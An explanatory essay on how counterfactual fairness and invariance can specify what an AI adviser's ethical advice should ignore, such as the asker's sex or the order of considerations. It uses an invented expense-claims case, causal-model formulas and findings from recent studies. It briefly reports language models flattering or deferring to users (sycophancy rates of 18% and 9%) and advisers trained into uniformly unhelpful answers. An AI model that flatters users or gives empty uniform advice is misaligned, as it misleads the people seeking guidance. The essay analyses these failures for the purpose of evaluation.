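# Using causal and counterfactual invariance to specify what ethical advice must ignore

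## What it means for ethical advice to ignore a feature

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, for instance had a woman been a man. Counterfactual invariance extends this requirement to any feature of a system's input, demographic or not. Both ideas come from machine learning and use causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some facts bring about others. Researchers have lately applied them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these systems what they ought to do, and the answer should depend on the morally relevant facts, not on the asker's sex or which consideration the asker mentioned first. This requirement is easy to accept but harder to state exactly enough to train a model on it or check whether a model complies.

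### The expense-claims case

An employee discovers that a colleague has padded expense claims by 400 euros, and asks a language model whether to report it. In this example, *A* is the asker's sex, *R* is the risk that the asker will face retaliation at work for reporting, *W* is the wording of the request, *S* is the answer the asker hopes to get, and *Y* is the model's advice. At its simplest, *Y* is a verdict, "report it" or "don't", but a real reply also has reasons, assumptions and a tone, which can differ between replies with the same verdict.

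In this section, the case is the situation in the world, including the colleague, the firm and the money. The report is the text in which the asker describes the case to the model. The adviser is the model, treated as a function that takes a report and returns advice. The adviser has access to the case only through the report, so the asker's sex can affect the advice only if it leaves some trace in the text or in what the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations with the asker.

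The answer people hope for can also affect how they describe the case. An employee who dislikes the colleague may write that he "has been stealing from the company", while one who would rather stay out of it may write that he "rounded up a few receipts", even though the sum is 400 euros in both cases. There is some evidence that such pressure affects a model's answers. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports a rate of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) of 18% in conversations where people pushed back against the model and 9% where they did not. This is a correlation, and people may push back more on subjects where the model already tends to flatter, but it is reason enough to keep *S* as a separate variable.

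### People, askers and tellings

Each feature that might sway the advice belongs to the people in the case, the person asking, or the way the case is described.

The advice can depend on the colleague's job but should ignore the colleague's ethnicity. If the colleague also approves the team's budget, the asker has a reason to take the matter to someone outside the team, so the advice should change. It should stay the same if the only difference is that the colleague's name suggests a different ethnic background.

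The asker's features divide in the same way. An employee on a temporary contract whose manager is a friend of the colleague runs a real risk by speaking up. Good advice to that person might start with using a confidential channel or keeping copies of the receipts. Advice to someone in a secure post would not need to start there, so *R* should make a difference. The asker's sex is not by itself a reason to change the advice, but it could matter indirectly. If women at this firm suffer more retaliation than men when they complain, then *A* affects *R*, and *R* rightly affects *Y*. This makes *R* a mediator, a variable that passes on the influence of another. Whether advice may depend on sex through that mediator is a separate decision.

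How a case is told includes the order of the considerations, the wording and the length. Suppose the adviser recommends reporting when the asker mentions the missing money before the colleague's sick child, but recommends silence when the same two sentences are reversed. Nothing in the case explains the difference. Wording is less simple because it can convey facts. "I saw the altered receipts" and "I heard that someone altered the receipts" are worded similarly, but the second is hearsay and should lead to more cautious advice.

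Knowing which kind a feature belongs to therefore does not settle whether advice should ignore it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) describes two opposite errors. A model that uses too little information about a person gives general, unhelpful answers, while one that relies too heavily on that information may defer to the person or talk down to someone presumed less capable. Someone has to write a specification of what the advice may and may not depend on. A feature that the specification rules out is called a protected feature.

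### How a causal model works

The claim that advice "would have been the same" had the asker been a man is about something that did not happen, and a causal model can give it a precise meaning. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses Judea Pearl's definition of a causal model. The model contains observable variables, such as the asker's sex or the length of the report, and background factors, which influence the observable variables but are not caused by anything in the model. It also contains an equation for each observable variable, which computes that variable from other variables and the background factors. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. The arrows may not form a loop, so nothing causes itself.

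A small model needs only two observable variables. *D* is the device on which the asker types, 1 for a phone and 0 for a keyboard. *L* is the length of the report in words. Suppose that

*L* = 200 − 80 × *D* + *U*

where *U* is a background factor that collects everything else about this asker that makes the report longer or shorter, such as talkativeness or hurry. The equation for *D* is trivial: *D* equals whatever device the asker had to hand. In the graph one arrow runs from *D* to *L* and another from *U* to *L*. The numbers are invented.

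An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the effects follow. Formally, it replaces the variable's own equation with a constant. If an experimenter gives every asker a laptop, *D* is 0 for all of them, whatever they would have used otherwise, and the equation for *L* doesn't change.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farmer's sprinkler to explain how intervening differs from observing. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these affect how slippery the pavement is. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, those days will come mostly from certain seasons, with their typical rainfall. Turning the sprinkler on by hand for ten minutes removes the season's influence on it, so the farmer learns what the sprinkler itself does. Comparing people who ask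 for advice on phones with people who ask at keyboards could mislead in the same way as looking only at those days. Perhaps many phone users write on the train home, an hour after finding the receipts, while people at keyboards have slept on it, in which case their reports would differ for reasons unrelated to the device.

A counterfactual goes further than an intervention because it concerns a particular asker about whom we already know something. For example, if an asker wrote a 150-word report on a phone, a counterfactual question is how long that report would have been on a keyboard. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard procedure for answering such questions in three steps they call abduction, action and prediction.

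1. Infer the background factors from what was observed. With *D* = 1 and *L* = 150, the equation reads 150 = 200 − 80 + *U*, so *U* = 30. This asker writes 30 words more than the equation gives for a phone user with *U* = 0.
2. Change the feature. Strike out the equation for *D* and write *D* = 0.
3. Recompute everything else, keeping the background factors from the first step. *L* = 200 − 0 + 30 = 230.

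The answer is 230 words, rather than the 200 the equation gives for a keyboard user with *U* = 0, because this asker is wordier than that user and would have been on a keyboard too. Kusner and colleagues stress that a counterfactual compares a person with that same person under a changed feature, rather than comparing two people with similar recorded features. In realistic models, the observations seldom determine a single value of *U*. The first step then gives a range of values with probabilities, and the other two steps are run for each value.

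In the counterfactual sense, an adviser ignores the device if it gives the same advice on the 150-word report as on the 230-word report that the same asker would have typed at a keyboard. But the 80 extra words might be padding, or they might mention that the colleague has done this before. In the second case, the device has affected which morally relevant facts reached the adviser, so identical advice would be a mistake. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it has a variable for length but none for content.

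Choosing the direction of the arrows also requires outside knowledge. Kaddour and colleagues point out that the sprinkler graph would imply the same statistical dependences among the variables if its arrows were reversed, so that slippery pavements led to rain. The farmer rejects the reversed graph based on common sense about weather. Common sense is a much weaker guide to the effect of a person's sex on how they describe a workplace dispute.

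### From loans to advice

Kusner and colleagues had in mind decisions about people in insurance, lending, hiring and policing. Systems that make such decisions learn from past records, which may contain prejudice. Their test problem was predicting success in law school.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) then applied the idea to text in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They studied classifiers, programs that assign a label to a passage, such as "positive" or "negative" to a restaurant review. Developers were already testing these programs by hand, for example by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking whether the label changed. Veitch and colleagues turned this kind of test into a definition and dropped the restriction to demographic groups. The feature could now be a film's genre, a reviewer's mood, or anything else an analyst thinks should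 not matter.

Later work studied language models. In 2025, according to Demir and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues put bounds on the probability that a model responds without bias to prompts that differ in such a feature, using an automatic detector to judge bias. In 2026, Demir and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, studied open-ended answers, which have no labels to compare and can give the same advice in different words. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, improved the answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups.

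In a loan decision, the applicant supplies the data, has the protected attribute and bears the outcome. The expense-claims case splits these roles between two people, a difference the formulas do not show. The asker writes the report and may face retaliation, while the colleague may lose a job over the advice and never gets to describe the case. A specification for loans can protect one person's attributes, but one for ethical advice has to consider at least two people and a text that only one of them wrote.

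### How often people ask

Estimates of how much advice people seek from chatbots range from a very small share to nearly half, mostly because they measure different things. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports OpenAI research in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The same research classed 49% of messages as "Asking", which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* takes as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. But "Asking" includes plain requests for information, so the 49% figure is little help in estimating how often people seek ethical advice.

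Anthropic researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced these to about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that roughly 38,000, or 6%, asked what the person should do in their own life. Career questions made up 26% of these. Ethics was one of nine categories and not among the four largest. The ethics category probably understates how often ethical questions come up, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a question about a colleague's expense claims could easily have ended up under careers.

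*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on requests for judgement. The researchers separated prompts that ask the model for a verdict ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") from prompts that ask only for considerations to weigh. In ThoughtTrace, a collection of conversations from 1,058 users gathered in 2026, 38% of prompts were subjective personal questions. Among those about what to believe, whether about other people's motives or about right and wrong, more than 90% asked for a verdict. The researchers also obtained 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and the share of prompts that asked the model to make a judgement or decision rose steadily over that period. They had selected these 52 people because they already used chatbots for personal matters, so the rise in that share is more informative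 than its level. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used the model most.

Surveys suggest that many people ask chatbots for advice at least occasionally. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The sample was small, and most participants used chatbots heavily for everything. Larger surveys of related uses show lower rates. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) describes a poll in which 11% of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from it, though the pollster added that people still turn to family and friends for counsel far more readily.

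Some of those who do ask give the answer great weight. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a group of exchanges in which users kept returning with questions such as "am I doing the right thing" and often adopted the model's moral vocabulary.

Some groups ask language models for advice more than others. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular UK users turn to them for personal and emotional support, women more often than men. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 American adults how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot. Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought such advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two studies), largely because they sought more moral advice from everyone. If an adviser's verdicts changed with the asker's sex or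 religion, the change would most affect the groups that ask most.

### What someone has to fill in

The formal definitions of counterfactual fairness and invariance apply only after someone has chosen which features must be ignored. Kusner and colleagues take the protected attributes as given. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependences are spurious in each problem. Demir and colleagues labelled each pair of prompts according to whether the demographic difference mattered to a correct answer, under a policy they developed with domain experts. Someone must also draw the causal graph and decide whether the asker's sex may affect the advice by changing the risk of retaliation. The case of the employee with the receipts therefore raises two questions, whether a formula can express what advice must ignore and who makes the choices that the formula leaves open.

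## Writing the requirement as a formula

### Counterfactual fairness, symbol by symbol

Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition for a predictor, a program that estimates some outcome, such as a law student's first-year grades. They call the true outcome *Y* and the estimate *Ŷ*. An adviser has no such outcome to estimate, so here *Y* is the advice itself and takes the place of *Ŷ*. An adviser is then counterfactually fair if

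P(*Y*(*A*←*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y*(*A*←*a′*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every piece of advice *y* and every value *a′* that the protected feature could take.

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". *A* is the protected feature, say the asker's sex. Its actual value is *a*, and *a′* is another value. *X* is everything else we observe about the asker, which for a chatbot is mainly the report, and *x* is the report the chatbot received. *U* stands for the background factors, and the arrow in *A*←*a* marks an intervention that sets *A* to *a*. Suppose a woman sends the report *x*. The left side is the probability that she actually gets advice *y*, and the right side is the probability that she would have got it if she had been a man.

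The part after the bar is the same on both sides, which is easy to get wrong. If the right side had *A* = *a′* after the bar, the formula would compare her with men who happened to send the same text. In the phone example, the asker with the 150-word report had *U* = 30, whereas someone who typed 150 words at a keyboard would have *U* = −50 and be a much terser person.

The definition allows the adviser to use the protected feature. Suppose that feature is the device, and the adviser asks for more detail whenever a report has fewer than 180 words. It fails the definition because it would ask for more detail on a 150-word phone report but not on the 230-word report the same asker would have typed at a keyboard. If it first adds 80 words to the count for every phone report, it uses a count of 230 in both cases and passes. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear model,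 in which a predictor fitted to *X* alone is unfair but one fitted by the same method to *X* and *A* together is fair.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues have a shorter formula. An adviser *f* is counterfactually invariant to a feature *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all *z* and *z′*.

*X*(*z*) is the report that the adviser would have received had someone set *Z* to *z* and left everything else alone. Each asker has one possible report for each value of *Z*, and the adviser must give the same answer to all of them. (Veitch and colleagues add "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.) *Z* can be the asker's sex or the order in which the asker lists the considerations.

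One definition compares probabilities and the other compares answers, but Fawkes and Evans (2023) showed in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the two are equivalent for an adviser that computes its answer from the report. Such an adviser has only one possible answer to a given report, so the left side of Kusner and colleagues' formula puts all its probability on that answer. The right side must do the same, which means every counterfactual version of the report gets the same answer.

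That argument fails for an adviser whose answers are partly random, as a chatbot's are. Suppose an adviser says "report it" with probability 0.7 whatever the asker's sex. It is counterfactually fair, because the probabilities match. But if we run it independently on the woman's report and the man's, the two verdicts agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition under which the two answers must match with probability 1. They did not adopt it, partly because it is unclear whether independent randomness is unfair.

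The looser reading seems right for language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a study of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, found that four models changed their answers on 4–13% of dilemmas when asked again about the identical text. All four would therefore fail the strict definition even when the text stayed the same. So for a model that samples its answers, *f*(*x*) is best read as the whole distribution of answers to *x*.

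### Equal averages

A weaker requirement compares populations:

P(*f*(*X*) | do(*Z* = *z*)) = P(*f*(*X*) | do(*Z* = *z′*)).

"Do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. If *Z* is sex, the formula requires that each piece of advice go to the same share of askers in a world where every asker is a woman as in one where every asker is a man.

Counterfactual invariance implies equal averages, since shares cannot change if nobody's advice does. The reverse implication fails, as Fawkes and Evans show with an example that needs only two coin flips. Translated to the expense-claims case, half the askers write formally and half casually, whatever their sex, and the adviser follows this rule:

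| How the asker writes | Advice to a woman | Advice to a man |
|---|---|---|
| Formally | Report it | Don't |
| Casually | Don't | Report it |

Half of the askers would hear "report it" whether all of them were women or all were men. Yet every asker would have received the opposite advice had their sex been different. Kusner and colleagues reject the weaker requirement because it would accept strong discrimination against half the population if the other half gained as much.

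Equal averages can hide more dependence when an adviser's verdicts are more evenly split. By Fawkes and Evans's calculation, if half of the women and half of the men hear "report it", the share of askers whose advice depends on their sex could be anything from none to all. If 90% of each sex hear it, that share is at most 20%. Veitch and colleagues also derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, but like equal averages, these patterns don't prove that a predictor is invariant.

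No experiment on a population can close this gap. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example. Let *U* be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one world a person's outcome is *U* under both settings of the feature, and in another it is *U* under one setting and 1 − *U* under the other. Under either setting, outcomes have the same even spread in both worlds. But someone whose outcome was 0.9 would have had 0.9 under the other setting in the first world and 0.1 in the second. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that different sets of equations can imply the same results for interventions but different counterfactuals.

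An adviser is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because anyone with access to the model can run it on two texts and compare the answers. The table's adviser would fail that comparison. But nobody can observe the second text, which is the report this woman would have written had she been a man.

### Invariance under a list of edits

Testers usually make that second text by editing the first. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a program that scored comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They write Φ(*x*) for the set of edited versions of a text *x*, and require that

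|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ ε for every text *x* and every *x′* in Φ(*x*).

Here *f* returns a number and ε is a tolerance. For the expense-claims case, *f*(*x*) could be the probability that the adviser says "report it", and Φ(*x*) could contain every reordering of the sentences that state the considerations.

When the protected feature is order and the tolerance is zero, this requirement is the same as counterfactual invariance, because setting the order by hand produces exactly the reordered text. The two differ when the protected feature is sex, because changing "as a woman" to "as a man" leaves the rest of the report unchanged, whereas the rest might also have been different if the writer had been a man. Suppose that women at this firm hedge more ("I may be wrong, but"). An adviser that ignores the words "woman" and "man" but gives softer advice to anyone who hedges would then pass the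 word-swap test but fail counterfactual invariance.

Edit lists can also produce unrealistic texts. If the report mentions the asker's maternity leave, swapping "woman" for "man" yields a text that hardly any man would have written. An adviser could be invariant across all realistic reports and still change its advice for this one. Edit invariance is therefore weaker than counterfactual invariance only if the intervention could have produced every edited text. Otherwise, neither implies the other. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that word swaps capture only part of the problem. For example, turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews requires changing "church" as well.

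Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Garg and colleagues leave out pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since only one of them is a common insult. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a manual check that its added passages were morally irrelevant, but does not guarantee this for all purposes.

The edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used show why such caution is reasonable. Some are plainly trivial, such as changing the weather. Others retell the story in the third person. One adds a sentence like "They've done this kind of thing before", which they class as a persuasion cue. But if the story is about a colleague who pads expense claims, that sentence is evidence of a repeated offence, and a good adviser would consider it.

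The results also depended heavily on the type of edit. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within the models' own inconsistency, while changes in point of view changed 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under trivial edits but changed with the point of view, so an adviser that passes a test with one set of edits may well fail with another.

### What has to stay the same in a written answer

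So far the formulas have treated advice as a verdict or a number. Applied to a chatbot's full reply, *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) would require identical wording, and a single changed pronoun would break it. Demir and colleagues, in their study of how to train for invariance, apply the requirement to an extracted content *H*(*Y*) instead. *H* takes a reply and returns its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For a matched pair, meaning two reports *x* and *x′* that differ only in one chosen feature, they require

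P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*) ≈ P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x′*) for every content *h*.

Two replies that give the same advice in different words now count as equal. But Demir and colleagues acknowledge that *H* has no general form for open-ended text, so anyone using the formula has to choose one.

Suppose the adviser tells a man to send the receipts to the finance director, and tells a woman to do the same after considering whether she can cope with the stress. The adviser is invariant if *H* returns only the verdict, but not if *H* also returns the reply's assumptions about the asker. Invariance under a detailed *H* implies invariance under any coarser one that can be computed from it, but the reverse does not hold. Almost every adviser fails when *H* returns the entire text, and every adviser passes when it returns nothing.

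A detailed *H* catches more, but people apply it less consistently. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form replies by whom they blamed, the two agreed on 66.1% with five categories and on 88.7% when they judged only whether the reply blamed the narrator. Asking the model for a one-word verdict avoids the sorting, but it changes the advice as well as the measurement. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied only how they requested the verdict, for example by asking for the explanation first, verdicts matched across structured prompts just 67.6% of the time.

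The choice of *H* can decide what a study concludes. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distracting material. The distractions significantly changed how many features the models listed, but the meaning of the lists, compared using numerical representations of the text, stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold. The models were therefore invariant when *H* was overall meaning but not when it was the number of features. Kilov and colleagues chose meaning and drew an optimistic conclusion. Their choice is defensible, but a similarity score for a whole list could miss one dropped consideration, such as the risk of retaliation in the case of the employee with the receipts.

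### The adviser that always says the same thing

An adviser that answers every report with "talk to someone you trust" satisfies every requirement above with a tolerance of zero. It gives the same answer to *X*(*z*) and *X*(*z′*) for every feature *Z*, whatever the causal graph, the list of edits or the choice of *H*. This is possible because, as Kusner and colleagues note, their definition does not address how good a predictor is.

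Training can produce a model that is invariant but of little use. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues penalised a classifier for depending on a feature it should ignore, and when they set the penalty too high, it gave every input the same label. Demir and colleagues first trained a model only on conversations that mention no person, and they describe it as "invariant and unhelpful".

Exact invariance may even require an adviser to give the same advice whatever the report says. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models whose variables take discrete values and all depend on the protected feature, only constant functions are invariant. The exceptions need an exact coincidence. In the phone example, typing on a phone removes exactly 80 words, so an adviser could divide the report's length by 80 and use only the remainder. The remainder is 70 for both the 150-word and the 230-word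 report, so this adviser is invariant to the device without being constant. It would also be useless, and it would stop being invariant if phones removed 79 words for some askers. If an asker's sex affects every part of a report, an adviser that is exactly invariant to sex will almost always be constant.

A specification therefore needs a second condition, that advice must change when relevant facts change. Software testers already use both conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed invariance tests for language programs alongside "directional expectation" tests, in which an edit should change the output in a particular direction. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive. In tests that added such negative phrases, Google's commercial system at the time failed in 34.6% of cases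 and Microsoft's in 0.8%.

For advice, the sensitivity condition can list pairs of values of a relevant fact and state how the advice should differ within each pair. If *R*, the risk of retaliation, goes from low to high, the probability that the adviser suggests a confidential channel must rise. If the asker's evidence goes from "I saw" to "I heard", the probability that the adviser firmly says "report it" must fall. The condition has to specify the direction of the change because an adviser that became bolder on hearsay would also be responding to the facts.

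The invariance condition covers all values of the protected feature, but the sensitivity condition covers only the pairs on the list. This is because advice need not change with every difference in a relevant fact, such as 400 euros becoming 401. An adviser can satisfy both conditions and still give bad advice on anything they don't cover.

The sensitivity and invariance requirements can also contradict each other. If women at the firm face more retaliation, changing the asker from a woman to a man lowers *R*. Sensitivity to *R* may then require different advice, while invariance to sex forbids it. In that case, no adviser can satisfy both requirements unless the specification allows sex to influence the advice through *R*.

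### How small tolerances add up

One way to avoid constant advisers is to require approximate rather than exact equality. Russell, Kusner and colleagues do this in *When Worlds Collide* because experts often disagree about the right causal model. Each additional model adds constraints, and in the limit only constant predictors are fair in all of them. They therefore allow predictions to differ by up to ε, and where the causal model leaves the counterfactual uncertain, they require the difference to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

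With such a tolerance, the requirement is no longer transitive. Under exact equality, an adviser that treats report 1 like report 2 and report 2 like report 3 also treats report 1 like report 3. Under approximate equality, small differences can add up. Let *f*(*x*) again be the probability of "report it", with a tolerance of 0.05 for each edit. Ten successive edits can then move the probability by as much as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, for example from 0.75 to 0.25. The adviser would go from mostly recommending a report to mostly advising against one, even though every step was within the tolerance. The allowance δ adds up in a similar way. If each step may exceed the tolerance with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of ten does so can be as high as 0.5.

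If the ten edits only reorder sentences or swap synonyms, this drift is a failure, because the first and last reports describe the same case. A specification can rule it out by requiring that the highest and lowest probabilities across all versions differ by no more than 0.05. Garg and colleagues' rule already does this for a single identity word, since Φ(*x*) contains every substitute on their list. Checking combinations of edits requires more tests, because ten edits that can each be made or left out independently produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one report.

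Other chains join cases that really are different. An asker could write "I saw him alter the receipts", "I'm certain he altered the receipts", "I'm fairly sure he did", "I think he did", "people think he did" and finally "I heard he did". Each rewording looks too slight to matter, but the chain leads from an eyewitness account to a rumour. If the specification lists every step as irrelevant and requires exact invariance, the adviser must treat the rumour like the eyewitness account, which violates the sensitivity condition. A tolerance lets the advice change along the chain, as it should here, but also lets it change when the edits only reorder sentences.

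Someone has to say where along such a chain of edits the case becomes a different one. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may never notice the change, so it is safer to compare every version with the original report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made each edit directly to the original post, and two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts to see whether the core conflict was still there.

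## Drawing the causal model of a request for advice

The formulas for counterfactual fairness and invariance refer to a report that nobody wrote, such as the one a woman would have sent had she been a man. Different causal models imply different versions of that report, so the formulas have no definite meaning until someone supplies a model. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a tax authority that estimates from people's incomes how likely they are to have committed fraud. Nationality, *N*, is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income on a scale from 0 to 1 is

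*I* = 0.5 + 0.2 × *N* + *U*.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, which makes his *U* 0.2. Had he been an immigrant, his income would have been 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The authority's program is therefore counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives the same estimate at 0.7 as at 0.9. But if another analyst believes that nationality has no effect on income and deletes the term 0.2 × *N*, Bob's income in the revised model is 0.9 under either nationality. The program then counts as fair to him even if it treats low incomes as strong evidence of fraud.

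### Changing the text and changing the world

Advice comes about in steps. Some facts about the asker's life bring about others, as when sex affects the risk of retaliation. The asker then writes a report, and the adviser turns it into advice. Let *V* stand for everything else that shapes the text, such as the asker's style and the answer the asker hopes for. Then

*R* = *g*(*A*, *U*)

*X* = *h*(*A*, *R*, *V*)

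*Y* = *f*(*X*).

Nobody knows the exact equation for *R*, which models the world, or for *X*, which models how people write. But *f* is the adviser itself, which anyone with access can run. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) makes the same distinction for hiring software, where the equations behind an applicant's test scores are unknown but the equation for the prediction is the program.

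If the protected feature is punctuation or the order of the considerations, a tester needs only *f*. The tester moves the sentence about the sick child to the front, runs the adviser again and compares the answers. Nothing in the asker's life depends on where that sentence appears, so *g* and *h* don't matter.

The asker's sex is different because it has consequences outside the text. A tester can swap "woman" for "man", but this changes only *X*, not *R*. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, describes such experiments as manipulating a signal of race instead of race itself, and argues that what counts as a signal is partly a sociological and moral question. Even the effect of the signal is hard to isolate. As *Compared to What?* (2026) points out, the new words also differ from the old ones in how common they are and how they fit the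 grammar. If the advice changes, the tester can't be sure that sex was the reason.

Specifying an intervention in the world also requires saying when it happens. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) discusses law school applicants, whose college grades and test scores may depend on their sex. Changing an applicant's sex from birth may change the grades, but changing it at the moment of application should not, because the grades already exist. For the employee with the receipts, a change at the moment of writing would not affect their past at the firm but could still alter the future risk of retaliation. A change from birth might mean that the employee never joined the firm.

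*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a related difficulty with the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Someone who asserts this has to say what race is and why nearly everything else about Nora should stay fixed in the counterfactual. Someone writing a specification for an adviser has to answer the same questions before anyone can say whether the adviser complies.

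### The expense-claims case with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. *A* is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. The background factor *U* describes how well placed the asker is at the firm and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The risk of retaliation is high (*R* = 1) when *U* is below 0.2 for a man or below 0.4 for a woman, and low (*R* = 0) otherwise. Every asker states their sex and their risk truthfully. The adviser says "report openly" when *R* = 0 and "use the anonymous channel" when *R* = 1.

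A woman at low risk writes that she is a woman and that her job is secure, and the adviser tells her to report openly. If we edit the text to change "woman" to "man" and leave the sentence about her job alone, the adviser gives the same advice, because it uses only *R*, which is still 0. The same holds for a woman at high risk and for men, so editing *A* while holding *R* fixed changes nobody's advice.

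Now change *A* in the world and let *R* follow:

| Value of *U* | Share of people | Risk as a man | Risk as a woman | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | High | High | No |
| From 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | Low | High | Yes |
| 0.4 or more | 60% | Low | Low | No |

The advice changes for 20% of people. For a particular asker, the answer also depends on what we have observed, and we find it through the steps of abduction, action and prediction.

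If a man is at low risk, *U* must lie between 0.2 and 1, a range of width 0.8, because his risk would be high if *U* were below 0.2. If *A* were set to 1, his risk would be high for any *U* below 0.4, so his advice would change if *U* is between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%.

For a woman at high risk, *U* is below 0.4. If *A* were set to 0, her risk would stay high only if *U* were below 0.2, so the probability that her advice would change is 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%. Advice would never change for a man at high risk or a woman at low risk. Among men, 80% are at low risk and a quarter of those would get different advice, while among women, 40% are at high risk and half of those would. Both come to 20%, which matches the overall figure.

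In Kusner and colleagues' formula, the probability of "report openly" for the low-risk man is 1 on the left side and 0.75 on the right, so the adviser violates counterfactual fairness, although it passes every test that edits *A* in the text. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the specification lets sex influence advice through *R*.

### What a survey of the firm would leave open

An accurate survey could establish that 20% of men and 40% of women at the firm are at high risk, but not that changing *A* changes the advice for 20% of people. Suppose that women are at high risk when *U* is above 0.6, perhaps because colleagues resent women in strong positions. The survey would find the same percentages, but changing *A* would now change the advice for everyone with *U* below 0.2 or above 0.6, which is 60% of people. Every woman at high risk would have been at low risk as a man.

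Fawkes and Evans use a method that covers all the possibilities at once. It sorts people by what would happen to them under each value of the feature. Let λ be the share who would be at low risk as a man and as a woman. Since 80% of men are at low risk, 0.8 − λ of people would be at risk only as women. Since 60% of women are at low risk, 0.6 − λ would be at risk only as men. The remaining λ − 0.4 would be at risk either way. No share can be negative, so λ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The advice changes for

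(0.8 − λ) + (0.6 − λ) = 1.4 − 2λ

of people, which is anywhere from 20% to 60%. The survey fits every value in that range equally well.

### Patterns that an invariant adviser must show

Data can still help to rule out advisers that lack the statistical patterns Veitch and colleagues derived for invariant predictors. Those patterns depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, the text causes the label. When a film critic decides on a star rating and writes a review to match, the label causes the text. Requests for advice can be of either type. If lawyers read each report and write down the right advice, the text causes the label. If the label is a later audit's finding on whether the colleague padded the claims, what the colleague did came before the text and helped to cause it.

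Their Theorem 3.2 covers three situations. Here *T* is the label, *f*(*X*) is the adviser's output, *Z* is the protected feature, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| How the data came about | What must hold if *f* is invariant to *Z* |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *T* |
| The text causes the label. *Z* and *T* may have a common cause, but there is no selection on them | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* |
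| The text causes the label. There may be selection on *Z* and *T*, but they have no common cause and their association is purely spurious | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *T* |

Selection means that whether an example gets into the data depends on *Z* and *T*, as when a dataset contains only films with at least 100 reviews. An association is purely spurious if, once we know *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not affect, the rest of the text does not help predict the label.

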